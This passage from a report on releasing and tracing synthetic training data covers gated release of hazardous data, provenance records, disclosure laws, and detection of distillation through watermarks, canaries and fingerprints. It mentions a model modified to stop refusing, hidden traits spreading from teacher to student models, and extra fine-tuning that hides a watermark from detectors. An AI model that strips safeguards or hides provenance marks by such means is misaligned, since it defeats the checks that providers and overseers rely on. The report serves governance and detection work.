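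### Three invented cases

**Mathematics traces from an open-weight model.** A university group has 50,000 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for contest problems. The model's licence puts no condition on its outputs. Even without this file, a malicious trainer could run the same model on similar problems or download an existing set of traces. The group fine-tunes one copy of a student model on an existing set and another on its own data. The copy trained on the group's data scores 2 points higher on 500 tasks, a difference within the range of chance.

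The group also runs a refusal test and finds no change. Hidden traits are unlikely to spread because few people can afford to fine-tune DeepSeek's enormous base model. The problems also contain no personal details. The group should publish everything without a gate, since a gate would inconvenience students without stopping anyone. It should name the teacher model and the source of the problems, and include the test results.

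**Harmful requests and answers for training a filter.** A company has collected 30,000 dangerous requests, with answers from an open-weight model modified to stop refusing. It wants other developers to use the data to train filters that screen a model's output, so the answers have defensive value. In a similar case, *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of such filters, gated access to all four of its datasets and described the one with harmful answers as the most sensitive.

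The company can be more open with the requests than with the answers. An attacker would learn nothing from most requests, such as a one-line demand for a phishing email, so the company can publish these with their labels. Requests in which a specialist sets out a technical problem in detail should get the same protection as the answers.

How to release a dataset's answers depends on who wrote the dangerous content in them. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 biology prompts that *BioTIER* says models should refuse for the general public. Unedited answers from a model like that add little to what an attacker can already get, so manually approving each request for access is enough. The approval step is mainly there to make it harder to use the file against providers' fine-tuning services.

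Suppose, however, that a virologist corrected 600 of the answers so that the filter would learn from accurate examples. *BioTIER* measured whether models answered, not whether the answers were right, so accuracy may be what an attacker lacks. The company should remove those 600 answers from the gated file and share them only with a few vetted filter developers, preferably on the company's own computers. If it can't do that securely, it should publish only a description of them.

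**Agent transcripts containing users' details.** A start-up runs a customer-service agent on a closed model and has kept 8,000 transcripts, with names, addresses and complaints. The model provider's terms may forbid publishing them as training data. *AuditRepairBench* (2026), a collection of agent transcripts, openly releases a smaller version, controls access to the full transcripts where needed and doesn't redistribute the outputs of proprietary models that acted as judges. The start-up would need the provider's permission to go further than that.

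The customers haven't given permission, so the provider's permission wouldn't be enough. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, Hugging Face's policy restricts publishing other people's private information without explicit permission. Deleting names and addresses helps, but a complaint about a late wheelchair delivery to a small town may still identify the customer. Limiting access to approved users doesn't solve this either, because people who wrote to a shop did not agree to let strangers read their messages.

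The start-up should keep the transcripts private and create replacements with invented customers and an open-weight agent. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) released 2,433 synthetic conversations this way, none with real user content. The replacements will be less realistic and, if the open-weight agent is weaker, less useful for training. The start-up must also take care with any model it trains on the originals, because models can memorise text. The same project released a Chinese-language simulator trained on both real and synthetic conversations, so real text could still leak through the model even if the conversations are withheld.

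### Objections to restricting release

The most serious objection to restricting access to a dataset is that it harms science. Li and colleagues published their benchmark partly because private tests of dangerous abilities were limiting research on how to reduce those abilities. Vetting also tends to favor people with established reputations, so a student in a country with no AI safety institute may never qualify. At the US National Institutes of Health, the committees that decide who may use genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that are difficult or impossible to appeal.

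This is a convincing argument against making restriction the default, and it supports publishing ordinary instruction and mathematics data in full. It is less convincing for expert answers about weapons, where few legitimate users need the data and a mistake could be catastrophic. For such data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest remedies that would address much of the complaint: deadlines for decisions, an independent appeal, and lifting controls on a pathogen's data during a major outbreak. Authors who withhold data should also make narrower claims, since outsiders can't check them.

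Leaks are a practical problem for gates. If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

which is about 5% for 10 recipients and 63% for 200. A gate that admits hundreds of people will therefore probably leak eventually. It can still be worthwhile if the data loses its advantage quickly, as the s1 team's first set of traces did when a better teacher appeared. Delay is much less useful for accurate instructions on making a weapon, which stay dangerous for decades. That kind of data needs a very small group of recipients or an environment it can't leave.

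Authors also have an interest in judging their own work harmless. A widely used dataset brings citations, and "N/A" is quicker to write than a test report. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that self-regulation is probably inappropriate for pathogen data and propose an independent board. But people upload too many synthetic datasets each day for a board to review them all. A reasonable compromise is for authors to assess ordinary data themselves and publish their reasons, and to get an outside specialist's opinion when the data concerns biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The outside opinion would also help when an author might exaggerate the danger to attract attention or keep useful data from competitors.

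The last objection is that gates and content rules give a few hosts too much power. Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million datasets, and its policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), lets it moderate more types of content as machine learning advances. Its moderation has been uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face took down models that imitated Xi singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes how the company removed only some of the models that journalists had reported.

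These cases are a good reason to distrust broad discretion, but they concern removals. With a gate, the author decides whom to admit and can move the dataset to another host. Hosts could reduce the danger further by publishing specific rules on datasets that remove safeguards, giving reasons for each removal and offering an appeal. Hugging Face already accepts complaints about its moderation, and users can take disputes to a certified outside body.

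## Recording where the data came from

To clear licences, test for hidden traits and choose a form of release, people need to know which model generated a dataset, when, and from which prompts. Often only the person who created the dataset knows this, and the information is lost when they change jobs or upload the file without a description. A provenance record preserves it. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a web standard, provides a general data model for such records.

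Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components, covering its purpose, composition, collection, uses and upkeep. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without one. A synthetic dataset needs extra entries, because its main source is a model that its provider can update, withdraw or put under new terms.

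### What a useful record holds

The most important entry is the generating model and its exact version. A family name such as "Llama" is too vague, because the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 licenses set different conditions on student models. Also, hidden traits usually pass only to students that share the teacher's base model. For a model behind an API, the author should copy the dated identifier, since a general name can later point to a different model.

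The record should also give the date of generation, the type of account and a saved copy of the terms. Providers replace their terms pages, so a link isn't enough. It should include the prompts, or the source of the questions, and any system prompt. Training on insecure code did not make models misaligned when the conversations presented the code as educational, so a reviewer who sees only the answers can misjudge a dataset.

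The author should record how filtering and human edits changed the raw output, including the number of rows before and after filtering and the name of any model that scored or rewrote rows. The record should also list each parent dataset with its version and licence, and include a cryptographic hash of the final file.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 function produces a 64-character hash, and changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash shows that a downloaded copy is identical to the file the author described.

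Suppose a teachers' association builds a set of 100,000 physics questions with explained answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 60,000 of the answers, Gemma 3 wrote 30,000 and paid tutors wrote 10,000. The questions come from an existing collection whose licence requires only credit. The association's record could look like this:

| Entry | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
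| Writer of the answers | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 weights | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 14 paid tutors |
| Dates | 2–6 March 2026 | 9–10 March 2026 | March to May 2026 |
| Terms | MIT licence | Gemma terms, copy attached | Contracts assigning copyright |
| Prompts | Question and fixed instruction, attached | Question and fixed instruction, attached | Question and written guidelines, attached |
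| Filters | 84,000 written; kept if the result was correct | 41,000 written; kept if the result was correct | 10,600 written; a second tutor checked each |
| Human edits | Tutors corrected 4,000 rows | None | Not applicable |
| Average answer | 1,500 tokens | 400 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Parent dataset | Question collection 2.1, CC BY 4.0 | Question collection 2.1, CC BY 4.0 | Question collection 2.1, CC BY 4.0 |
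| SHA-256 | Hash of file A | Hash of file B | Hash of file C |

The association keeps the parts in separate files so that others can act on the record. A company that doesn't want to be bound by Gemma's list of prohibited uses can delete part B and keep 70,000 rows. If the rows were mixed and unlabelled, it would have to accept Gemma's conditions or give up the whole dataset. A reviewer can also see that a test for hidden traits should use Gemma 3 as the student, since few people can afford to fine-tune DeepSeek's base model.

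Each writer's share depends on whether the association counts rows or tokens. The tutors wrote 10% of the answers by rows. Part A has 90 million tokens, part B 12 million and part C 1.5 million, so by tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote 87%, Gemma 3 12% and the tutors just over 1%. The fine-tuning loss adds up over tokens, so the token shares better indicate what a student model will learn from. If the association counted the 4,000 corrected rows as human, it could advertise the dataset as 14% human by rows. The record should give both measures and explain who counts as the writer of an edited row.

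Recording where the data came from takes almost no extra work if the script that calls the model also writes the model's identifier, the date and the prompt into each row. Reconstructing these facts a year later may be impossible.

### Formats for the record

Software can search and compare these records only if authors use the same fields. The most widely used format is Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons. A Croissant file is a small structured text file that describes a dataset's files, columns and licence.

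Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, published on 29 January 2026, added a provenance vocabulary based on W3C's model. Dataset authors can use it to link a dataset to the one it derives from, describe the process that generated it and credit a person or program. They can attach these statements to the whole dataset, one file, one column or a single value. One example credits a column of labels to a program called SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2. Nearly all of the physics record would fit this vocabulary.

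Croissant requires only basic facts, such as the name, description, licence, creator and publication date, and recommends provenance and hashes. An earlier extension, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), suggests 16 values for how data was collected, from surveys to web scraping, but none for model-generated text. The Stanford team could have chosen "Web API" for Alpaca, which would have been accurate but would not have shown that a model wrote the text.

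NeurIPS has partly closed this gap for datasets submitted to its 2026 track. Authors who use its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* must state whether any of the content is synthetic. NeurIPS "strongly" encourages those who answer yes to name the seed data, the generator and its version, and to describe how they validated the output. For parent datasets, the minimum is a web address, and the licence is optional. An author can therefore complete the compulsory field by answering yes, without naming the generator.

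MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata in February, and the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, reported new adopters such as Common Crawl, Encord and HumanSignal. Most of these datasets have the metadata because hosts such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML add it automatically, and the count includes datasets with almost empty descriptions as well as those with full records.

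The 2025 NeurIPS datasets track is better evidence of what authors do themselves. NeurIPS found that 11.9% of submissions lacked licence information, although the metadata was mandatory. Few authors filled in the fields on collection practices, biases and sensitive content, which were then optional.

The Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), which come from companies that buy and exchange data, proposed eight headings: source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage. An author would disclose model-written text under generation method. Version 1.0.0 has 22 fields, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to a demonstration of the standards.

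OASIS, a standards organisation, took over the work in 2025 with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat and the US National Security Agency. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* set a target of late 2025 for the finished standard, but OASIS did not announce until May 2026 that a first draft had passed, with six yes votes when it needed five (OASIS, 2026). The charter cites a test in which IBM cut clearance time by 58% for third-party data and 62% for its own. This is useful evidence that records save work, but IBM helped to create the standards and already had a clearance process. A company without one might save less, or might first need a good deal of time to create records it had never kept.

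SPDX began as a format for software bills of materials, which list a program's components. SPDX (2024), version 3.0.1, also covers AI models and datasets. Its *Dataset* profile requires two licence entries for each dataset: the licence its publisher declared and the one the person preparing the record concluded was correct. For the Tamil translation of Alpaca, the declared licence would be GPL-3.0, while a careful reviewer would conclude that the original non-commercial condition still applied. With both entries in the record, the next user can see the disagreement. The profile has no equivalent requirement for synthetic data, so the person preparing the record would have to describe the teacher model in general fields.

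*Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (2025) explains how to prepare these records, but few people seem to do it well. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) reported slow adoption and many incomplete or inaccurate records. Use may grow if the draft revision of the ISO/IEC 5962 standard, which includes the dataset profile, becomes final and buyers begin to demand it.

An author who publishes openly should probably use Croissant with the provenance fields, because hosts already read it. It also helps to take the simpler step of putting the word "synthetic" in the dataset's title, as the UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* recommends, because a title is more likely than a separate metadata file to survive when the dataset is copied. The standard also recommends including a generation date, a contact address and an overview of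 the sources.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California and China all require some disclosure about synthetic data. None of them requires a dataset's author to publish anything like the physics record, because the rules apply to people who offer models or generated content to the public.

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for the summary on 24 July 2025. Providers must state whether they created synthetic data to train the model, or had someone create it, and what kind of data it was. They must name the generating models that are available on the market and describe any others, including their own unreleased ones. Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have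 until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from this one.

The synthetic-data entry requires providers to name the teacher model, which many dataset authors don't do, but it covers only data that the provider made or commissioned. Public datasets go in another part of the template, where the provider has to name only those that exceed 3% of all the public data it used of that type. A downloaded file of 52,000 chatbot answers would be far below 3% for almost any general-purpose model, so the public might never learn that it was used. Providers must also keep technical documentation on the type and provenance of their data and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, but providers of open-source models are generally exempt.

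The Act also treats data generation as part of training when it measures a model's compute. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings further duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Act's explanatory recitals include synthetic data generation in that total. Writing one token takes roughly two operations per active parameter of the teacher. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would therefore reach the threshold by data generation alone after writing

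10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹³ tokens

or 50 trillion. Even with a teacher that large, generating SYNTH's 80 billion tokens would take only 0.16% of the threshold. The rule prevents a developer from leaving a huge generation effort out of its total, but it makes no practical difference to ordinary datasets.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and made available to Californians, including models substantially modified by fine-tuning. The developer must post a high-level summary of the training data, including the data's sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. The developer must also disclose in the summary whether it used synthetic data generation. It may explain why, but need not name the model that generated the data.

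AB 2013 defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. This definition fits Alpaca well, since the teacher model wrote new tasks that resembled 175 seed examples. It fits less well when a teacher model answers existing questions for distillation, and a developer could argue that such data falls outside the definition.

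AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair competition. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible label on generated text, images, audio and video. They must also record in the file's metadata that the content is AI-generated, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures forbid maliciously removing or falsifying labels.

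Those metadata entries would make a good start to a provenance record, but they are attached to individual files. A dataset author who copies 10,000 answers into one table leaves the metadata behind, and a routine cleaning script may delete the visible labels. The labels and metadata are meant to protect people who read or watch the content, so any help they give a later trainer is incidental. China separately requires that training data come from lawful sources, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes, so a developer must look into the origin of its data.

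### Proposals for stronger duties

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) reviews 15 ways to govern AI through data. Three of its main recommendations are to require developers and vendors to report datasets, to better secure datasets and the methods that generate them, and to check the identity of vendors' customers.

Reporting to a government has an advantage over publication because a developer can disclose details that it would fight to keep from competitors. If vendors also had to report, officials could compare the two accounts. For example, if a vendor reported selling five million rows to a developer that had reported buying two million, the companies would have to explain the difference. This check fails when a developer generates the data itself, because there is no vendor to file a second report.

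It makes sense to secure a generation method when the method is the valuable part. Taori and colleagues thought the recipe was the risky part of Alpaca. A leaked pipeline for producing expert answers about pathogens would be worse than a leaked sample of the answers, because whoever obtained it could keep producing more. Keeping the method secret conflicts with the advice to publish prompts. For hazardous data, an author can publish a hash of the prompt file and show the file only to vetted reviewers, who can use the hash to confirm that the author hasn't changed it.

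Identity checks would require data vendors to know who their customers are, as banks must. These checks are promising where a few companies sell data that is expensive to recreate, such as specialists' worked solutions to virology problems. A vendor could refuse a suspicious buyer or alert the authorities. The checks would achieve little for ordinary instruction data, because it has free substitutes.

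Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that people can generate synthetic data covertly, which weakens all three proposals. *The Conscience Fallacy* suggests placing breaches under national oversight and licensing, and enforcing data rules through compute, because large training runs are easier to detect than files. That could work for the largest developers, but it would miss a run as small as Alpaca's, and the same paper concedes that small models can match larger ones when their training data is specific enough.

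### How records fail

Nearly every entry in a provenance record is a statement by someone with an interest in its content. An author who broke a provider's terms has a reason to leave out the teacher model, and honest authors can be wrong too. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used a language model. If some of the physics tutors did the same, part C would be partly synthetic, with an unknown teacher model, and the association would not know.

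Software also can't correct a record that contradicts itself. The Croissant specification describes one example policy as permitting general research, but the code below it permits only health and biomedical research. A person who followed the description and a program that enforced the code would apply different rules to the same dataset.

Mixing multiplies small gaps. Suppose a trainer combines ten datasets, and each has an 11.9% chance of lacking a licence, the rate that NeurIPS found. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all ten have one is

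(1 − 0.119)¹⁰ ≈ 0.28

So almost three in four mixtures would have at least one gap even if every stated licence were correct. People also build new mixtures from existing ones, and if they list only the datasets they combined directly, the next user has to trace the earlier ones.

Rewriting a dataset with another model can completely hide the teacher model that produced it. A trainer can collect answers from a closed model, have a permissively licensed open-weight model rephrase them, and publish the result as the open-weight model's output. That description is literally true, but much of the content came from the closed model, and hashes of the original rows no longer match anything in the published dataset. Readers can learn this from the provenance record only if the author discloses the input to the rewriting step, so the record should include the source of the prompts.

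Some resellers of access to commercial models log their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Even a buyer who wants to keep a truthful record can write down only what the reseller claims about which model answered, and the reseller may have substituted a cheaper one. The people who wrote the questions may not have known about the sale or consented to it.

### What an outsider can check

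An outsider can confirm that a file matches its hash. If the author posted the hash somewhere with a reliable date, the outsider can also show that the file existed by then. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, ties the record to that person or organisation. These checks detect tampering after publication, but they aren't evidence of who wrote the text, since someone can hash and sign a false record as easily as a true one.

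Open-weight teachers allow a better test. Anyone can load the model named in the record and calculate how probable it finds the answers, given the prompts. To compare the named model A with a rival candidate B on an answer of T tokens, the outsider computes

S = Σₜ [log p_A(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p_B(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the two models give to each token xₜ. A positive S favours A. Small differences accumulate quickly: an average advantage of 0.05 per token gives S = 75 over the 1,500 tokens of a typical DeepSeek-R1 answer in the physics set, which means that A was about e⁷⁵ times more likely than B to write it.

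The test needs the original prompts and the author's generation settings, and it weakens if someone has edited or rephrased the answers. It only compares candidates that the outsider has thought of, so the outsider could mistake a fine-tuned version of A for A. For a closed teacher, the outsider usually can't calculate the probabilities, but the provider could search its logs for the answers if it has kept the logs and is willing to help.

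No test of this kind can show that a record is complete. An outsider might confirm that DeepSeek-R1 wrote a sample of part A without knowing whether the association had used another teacher's answers to choose the prompts and then discarded them. The record also can't show who later trained on the dataset, because a trainer can delete the metadata and keep the text. To trace that use, an author has to put a detectable mark in the text itself.

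## Marking data so that training on it can be detected

The best-studied mark for text is a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider places in a model's word choices and can detect later with a secret key. Providers adopted watermarks to help people recognise AI-written text, but a model trained on enough watermarked text picks up a faint version of the pattern. Whoever holds the key can then look for that pattern in a suspect model's outputs.

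### How a green-list watermark works

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It acts every time the model chooses a token:

1. The model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
2. A program combines the secret key with the last few tokens of the text and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
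3. The generator picks a fixed share g of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as "green" for this position. The other tokens are "red".
4. The program adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token, and the model samples the next token from the adjusted scores.

The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout the text. Someone with the key can work out every green list from the text, without running the model, and count the green tokens.

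The constant has a large effect only where more than one word is likely. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, δ = 3 shifts the odds to e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the green word. If the model gives the red word a probability of 99.9%, the same δ lowers that probability only to 98%.

Text written without the key contains green tokens at a rate of about g. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test is

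z = (G − gT) ÷ √(T g (1 − g))

The z-score is the number of green tokens above the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance. In a 200-token passage with g = 0.25, chance would produce 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the passage has 80 green tokens, z is 30 ÷ 6.1, or about 4.9.

On a normal curve, a score that high has a probability of about one in two million. The normal curve is a poor approximation so far from the average, and the exact binomial calculation gives about one in 450,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors based on z produce more false positives than the formula predicts. The difference rarely matters to a teacher checking an essay, but anyone who accuses a company should use the exact calculation.

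SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, picks each token through a knockout tournament among many candidates drawn from the model's own probability distribution (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*). In each round, a keyed calculation on the preceding tokens gives every candidate a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and chance settles ties. The detector averages these values over the text, and the average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Unlike a green list, the method leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys.

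### Radioactivity

A student can learn a watermark because the green list depends on the preceding tokens. Each time a particular pair of words comes up, the watermark makes the teacher more likely to choose the next word from the same quarter of the vocabulary, and the student learns this pattern from the text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) measured this effect, which they call radioactivity, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*.

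Their experiment closely followed the Alpaca recipe. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark (g = 0.25, δ = 3, seeded by the two preceding tokens). They mixed these with unmarked pairs from the same model so that 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the data was marked, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-1-7B on each mixture. The fine-tuned models all averaged between 15.5% and 15.9% across four benchmarks. The marked data was therefore about as useful for training as unmarked data, unlike the output of methods that alter text so that models learn poorly from it.

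The strength of the evidence depended on the tester's access to the student and knowledge of its training data. With the student's weights, a tester can feed the teacher's watermarked text through the student and check whether the tokens it predicts are green. Through an API, the tester can only collect and score the student's answers. A provider knows the training data if it kept the answers it gave to the suspect's accounts. The p-values in the table are the probabilities that a student never exposed to the watermark would score at least as high.

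| Access to the student | Provider kept the answers | Provider has only new text from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| API only | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

A provider with logs can detect a small amount of copied text. In the hardest case, without the logs or the weights, it can detect copying only if the teacher wrote about a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

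The number of tokens the tester needs follows from the formula for z. If the student writes a share s of green tokens, the tester can expect a score of z after

T = z² g (1 − g) ÷ (s − g)²

If 27% of a student model's tokens are green, rather than the 25% expected without a watermark, a test needs about 11,700 tokens to reach z = 5 (25 × 0.1875 ÷ 0.0004). For a teacher model at 40%, it needs only about 210. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the excess over 25%, so a student at 26% requires about 47,000 tokens. At these lengths the average z-score is 5, so about half of all tests would fall short of it.

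Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens for the API test and scored about 600,000 of them. They scored tokens only after word sequences that were common in the teacher's text, because a student can learn the preference only for sequences in its training data. In one test with 75,000 scored tokens, this filter lowered the p-value from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹².

A watermark that is easy to detect in a passage can leave almost no trace in a student if several preceding tokens set the green list. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on marked text and scored 30,000 tokens from each. The average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, about 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and about 0.04 with four, which is very weak evidence. Longer sequences repeat less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn each preference. The version of SynthID-Text that Desyatirikov tested uses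 four preceding tokens by default.

### Detecting distilled students

A later study from Meta, *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), improved detection by looking at how the text would change a model trained on it, instead of counting green tokens. The tester first has the teacher answer a set of questions with its real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used. The tester then uses a small, clean model to calculate the gradient for each set of answers and for the suspect's answers. The gradient is the direction in which training on the answers would move the small model's parameters.

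All mathematics answers push the small model in much the same direction, so the tester subtracts the directions that answers from unrelated models share. What remains shows how closely the suspect's text matches each key. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoy keys that match at least as well as the real one) ÷ 1,000

A model that was not trained on the marked data is no more likely to match the real key than any of the decoys, so the real key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The calculation requires no assumption about green tokens.

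Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models of 24 designs, trained on mathematics reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Sander and colleagues' earlier method, applied to the same text, detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students that the new detector missed had learned little mathematics.

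The detector works well only when its questions cover the same subject as the training data. With three preceding tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 83% of student models when the questions resembled those in the training data, but only 10% with school mathematics problems and 4% with code. A provider therefore has to guess what the suspect copied, and a negative result on one subject is little evidence about the others.

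Chang and colleagues report that the signal survives light compression and further reinforcement learning, but that further supervised fine-tuning can hide it. After they trained students on unmarked general reasoning text, the detector identified only 3% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, which is no better than chance, even with the watermark that is easiest to detect. This training also raised the students' scores on school mathematics by 4.8 points. The method of Sander and colleagues still detected 92% of these students when testers had both the weights and the exact training text. A company that serves its student only through an API could therefore hide the mark with extra training that it might have done anyway.

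Two other results suggest that some watermarks pass to students more strongly. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) builds the watermark into the weights of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 40,000 passages from each of two such teachers. The detector flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of the students' individual texts, versus 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked teachers. This is far more evidence per text than the slight excess of green tokens in the earlier experiments, though all the training data was watermarked.

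*MarkTune* (2025) also trains a watermark into the weights. When a student of the same size learned from the teacher's full probability distribution, the detection rate fell only from 98.2% to 91.6%. Customers of a commercial API rarely see those probabilities, and the researchers did not test smaller students, so the result is more relevant to open-weight teachers than to closed ones.

### Who marks text today

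Providers mark text mainly because the EU's AI Act requires them to make generated text detectable by machine. According to the Australian professional body ACS, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the EU's code of practice on marking, and Google already embeds SynthID in most of its AI-generated text. Google has also released the text version of SynthID as open-source software that works with Hugging Face's tools (InfoQ, 2026), so a dataset author who generates text with an open-weight model can mark it without a provider's help.

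Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, according to *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026). According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company marks text from 19 models worldwide, including text from the API and cloud partners. This coverage matters for distillation because developers who extract answers in bulk usually need programmatic access. However, text from six older models may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the temperature or a similar setting that controls randomness.

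OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company planned to introduce its watermark first in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. API customers can choose whether to have their text marked, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). An optional mark may help an honest business meet its legal duties, but a developer who wants to copy GPT will leave it off, so OpenAI's watermark is much less useful than Anthropic's as evidence of distillation.

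The best-known public accusation, Anthropic's against three Chinese developers in February 2026, did not rest on a watermark. Anthropic announced its watermark six months later, so it can't support claims about text those developers collected earlier.

Authors can also mark existing text by having a language model rewrite it and add a watermark in the process. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) examines this approach, and *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies it to test questions so that a benchmark's creators can check whether a developer trained on them. Rewriting suits conversational instruction data better than legal or medical answers, where a small change of wording can introduce an error.

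### Canary strings, fingerprints and other signs

A canary is a distinctive piece of text that an author plants in a dataset to look for later in a model. BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests released in 2022, includes the same long random identifier in its files. Developers can search for the identifier to filter the tests out of their training data, and researchers can check whether a model has memorised it. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend that data producers develop canary tokens to detect unauthorised use.

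As with the decoy keys, the author can generate 1,000 random strings, plant one and keep the other 999 private. If the student assigns a higher probability to the planted string than to all the others, the p-value is 0.001. This test requires access to the student's probabilities. Through an API that doesn't return them, the author can only ask the model to complete the string, which usually works only if the string appeared many times in the training data.

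A student model that completes a long random string has certainly been exposed to that string, directly or through another model's outputs. But anyone who quotes the string on a web page can spread it to other training sets, and a trainer can delete a repeated line of random characters with one search. An author could instead plant invented facts, such as a detailed biography of a fictional chemist. These are harder to spot, but models trained by honest users of the dataset would learn the falsehoods too.

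Dataset inference needs no planted text. Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed it in 2021 as a way to test whether a model had trained on a whole dataset. A model usually finds its training examples slightly more predictable than similar examples it hasn't seen. The difference for a single example is too small to prove anything, but it adds up over many. If the average difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, comparing n examples from the dataset with n unseen ones gives

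z ≈ 0.1 × √(n ÷ 2)

which reaches 5 with 5,000 examples of each kind.

The unseen examples used for comparison must come from the same teacher, with the same kind of prompts and filters. If an author instead compares 5,000 answers that Claude wrote with 5,000 that people wrote, a student trained on some other collection of Claude's answers would also assign higher probabilities to the first group. The test also needs the student's probabilities, which many APIs don't provide. For unmarked text, Sander and colleagues found that related methods worked only when the tester had the student's weights and knew exactly which text might have been in its training data.

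A fingerprint is a pattern of behaviour that identifies a model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a suspect model derives from another through modification or distillation. For distillation, it assumes that the owner can write queries relevant to the task the suspect model may have copied. The owner can then compare the two models' answers. According to the paper, watermarks must be added in advance and may reduce a model's quality. Fingerprints avoid both problems and can be used on older models that providers never marked.

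However, two models can resemble each other even if neither was distilled from the other. They may have been trained on the same public web pages, the same open datasets or text from the same third model. A tester must show that the suspect model is more like the teacher than comparable models that were not distilled from it, and nobody outside the companies knows for certain which models those are.

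The weakest sign of distillation is a model that misidentifies itself. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is consistent with distillation, but a model can also learn to say it from the many ChatGPT conversations copied onto the web. A model that gives the right name is even weaker evidence against distillation, because a developer can train it to do so with a small set of conversations, as the Agaram team did.

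The table ranks these signs by the strength of a positive result as evidence that a developer distilled a particular teacher model.

| Rank | Sign | What a positive result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
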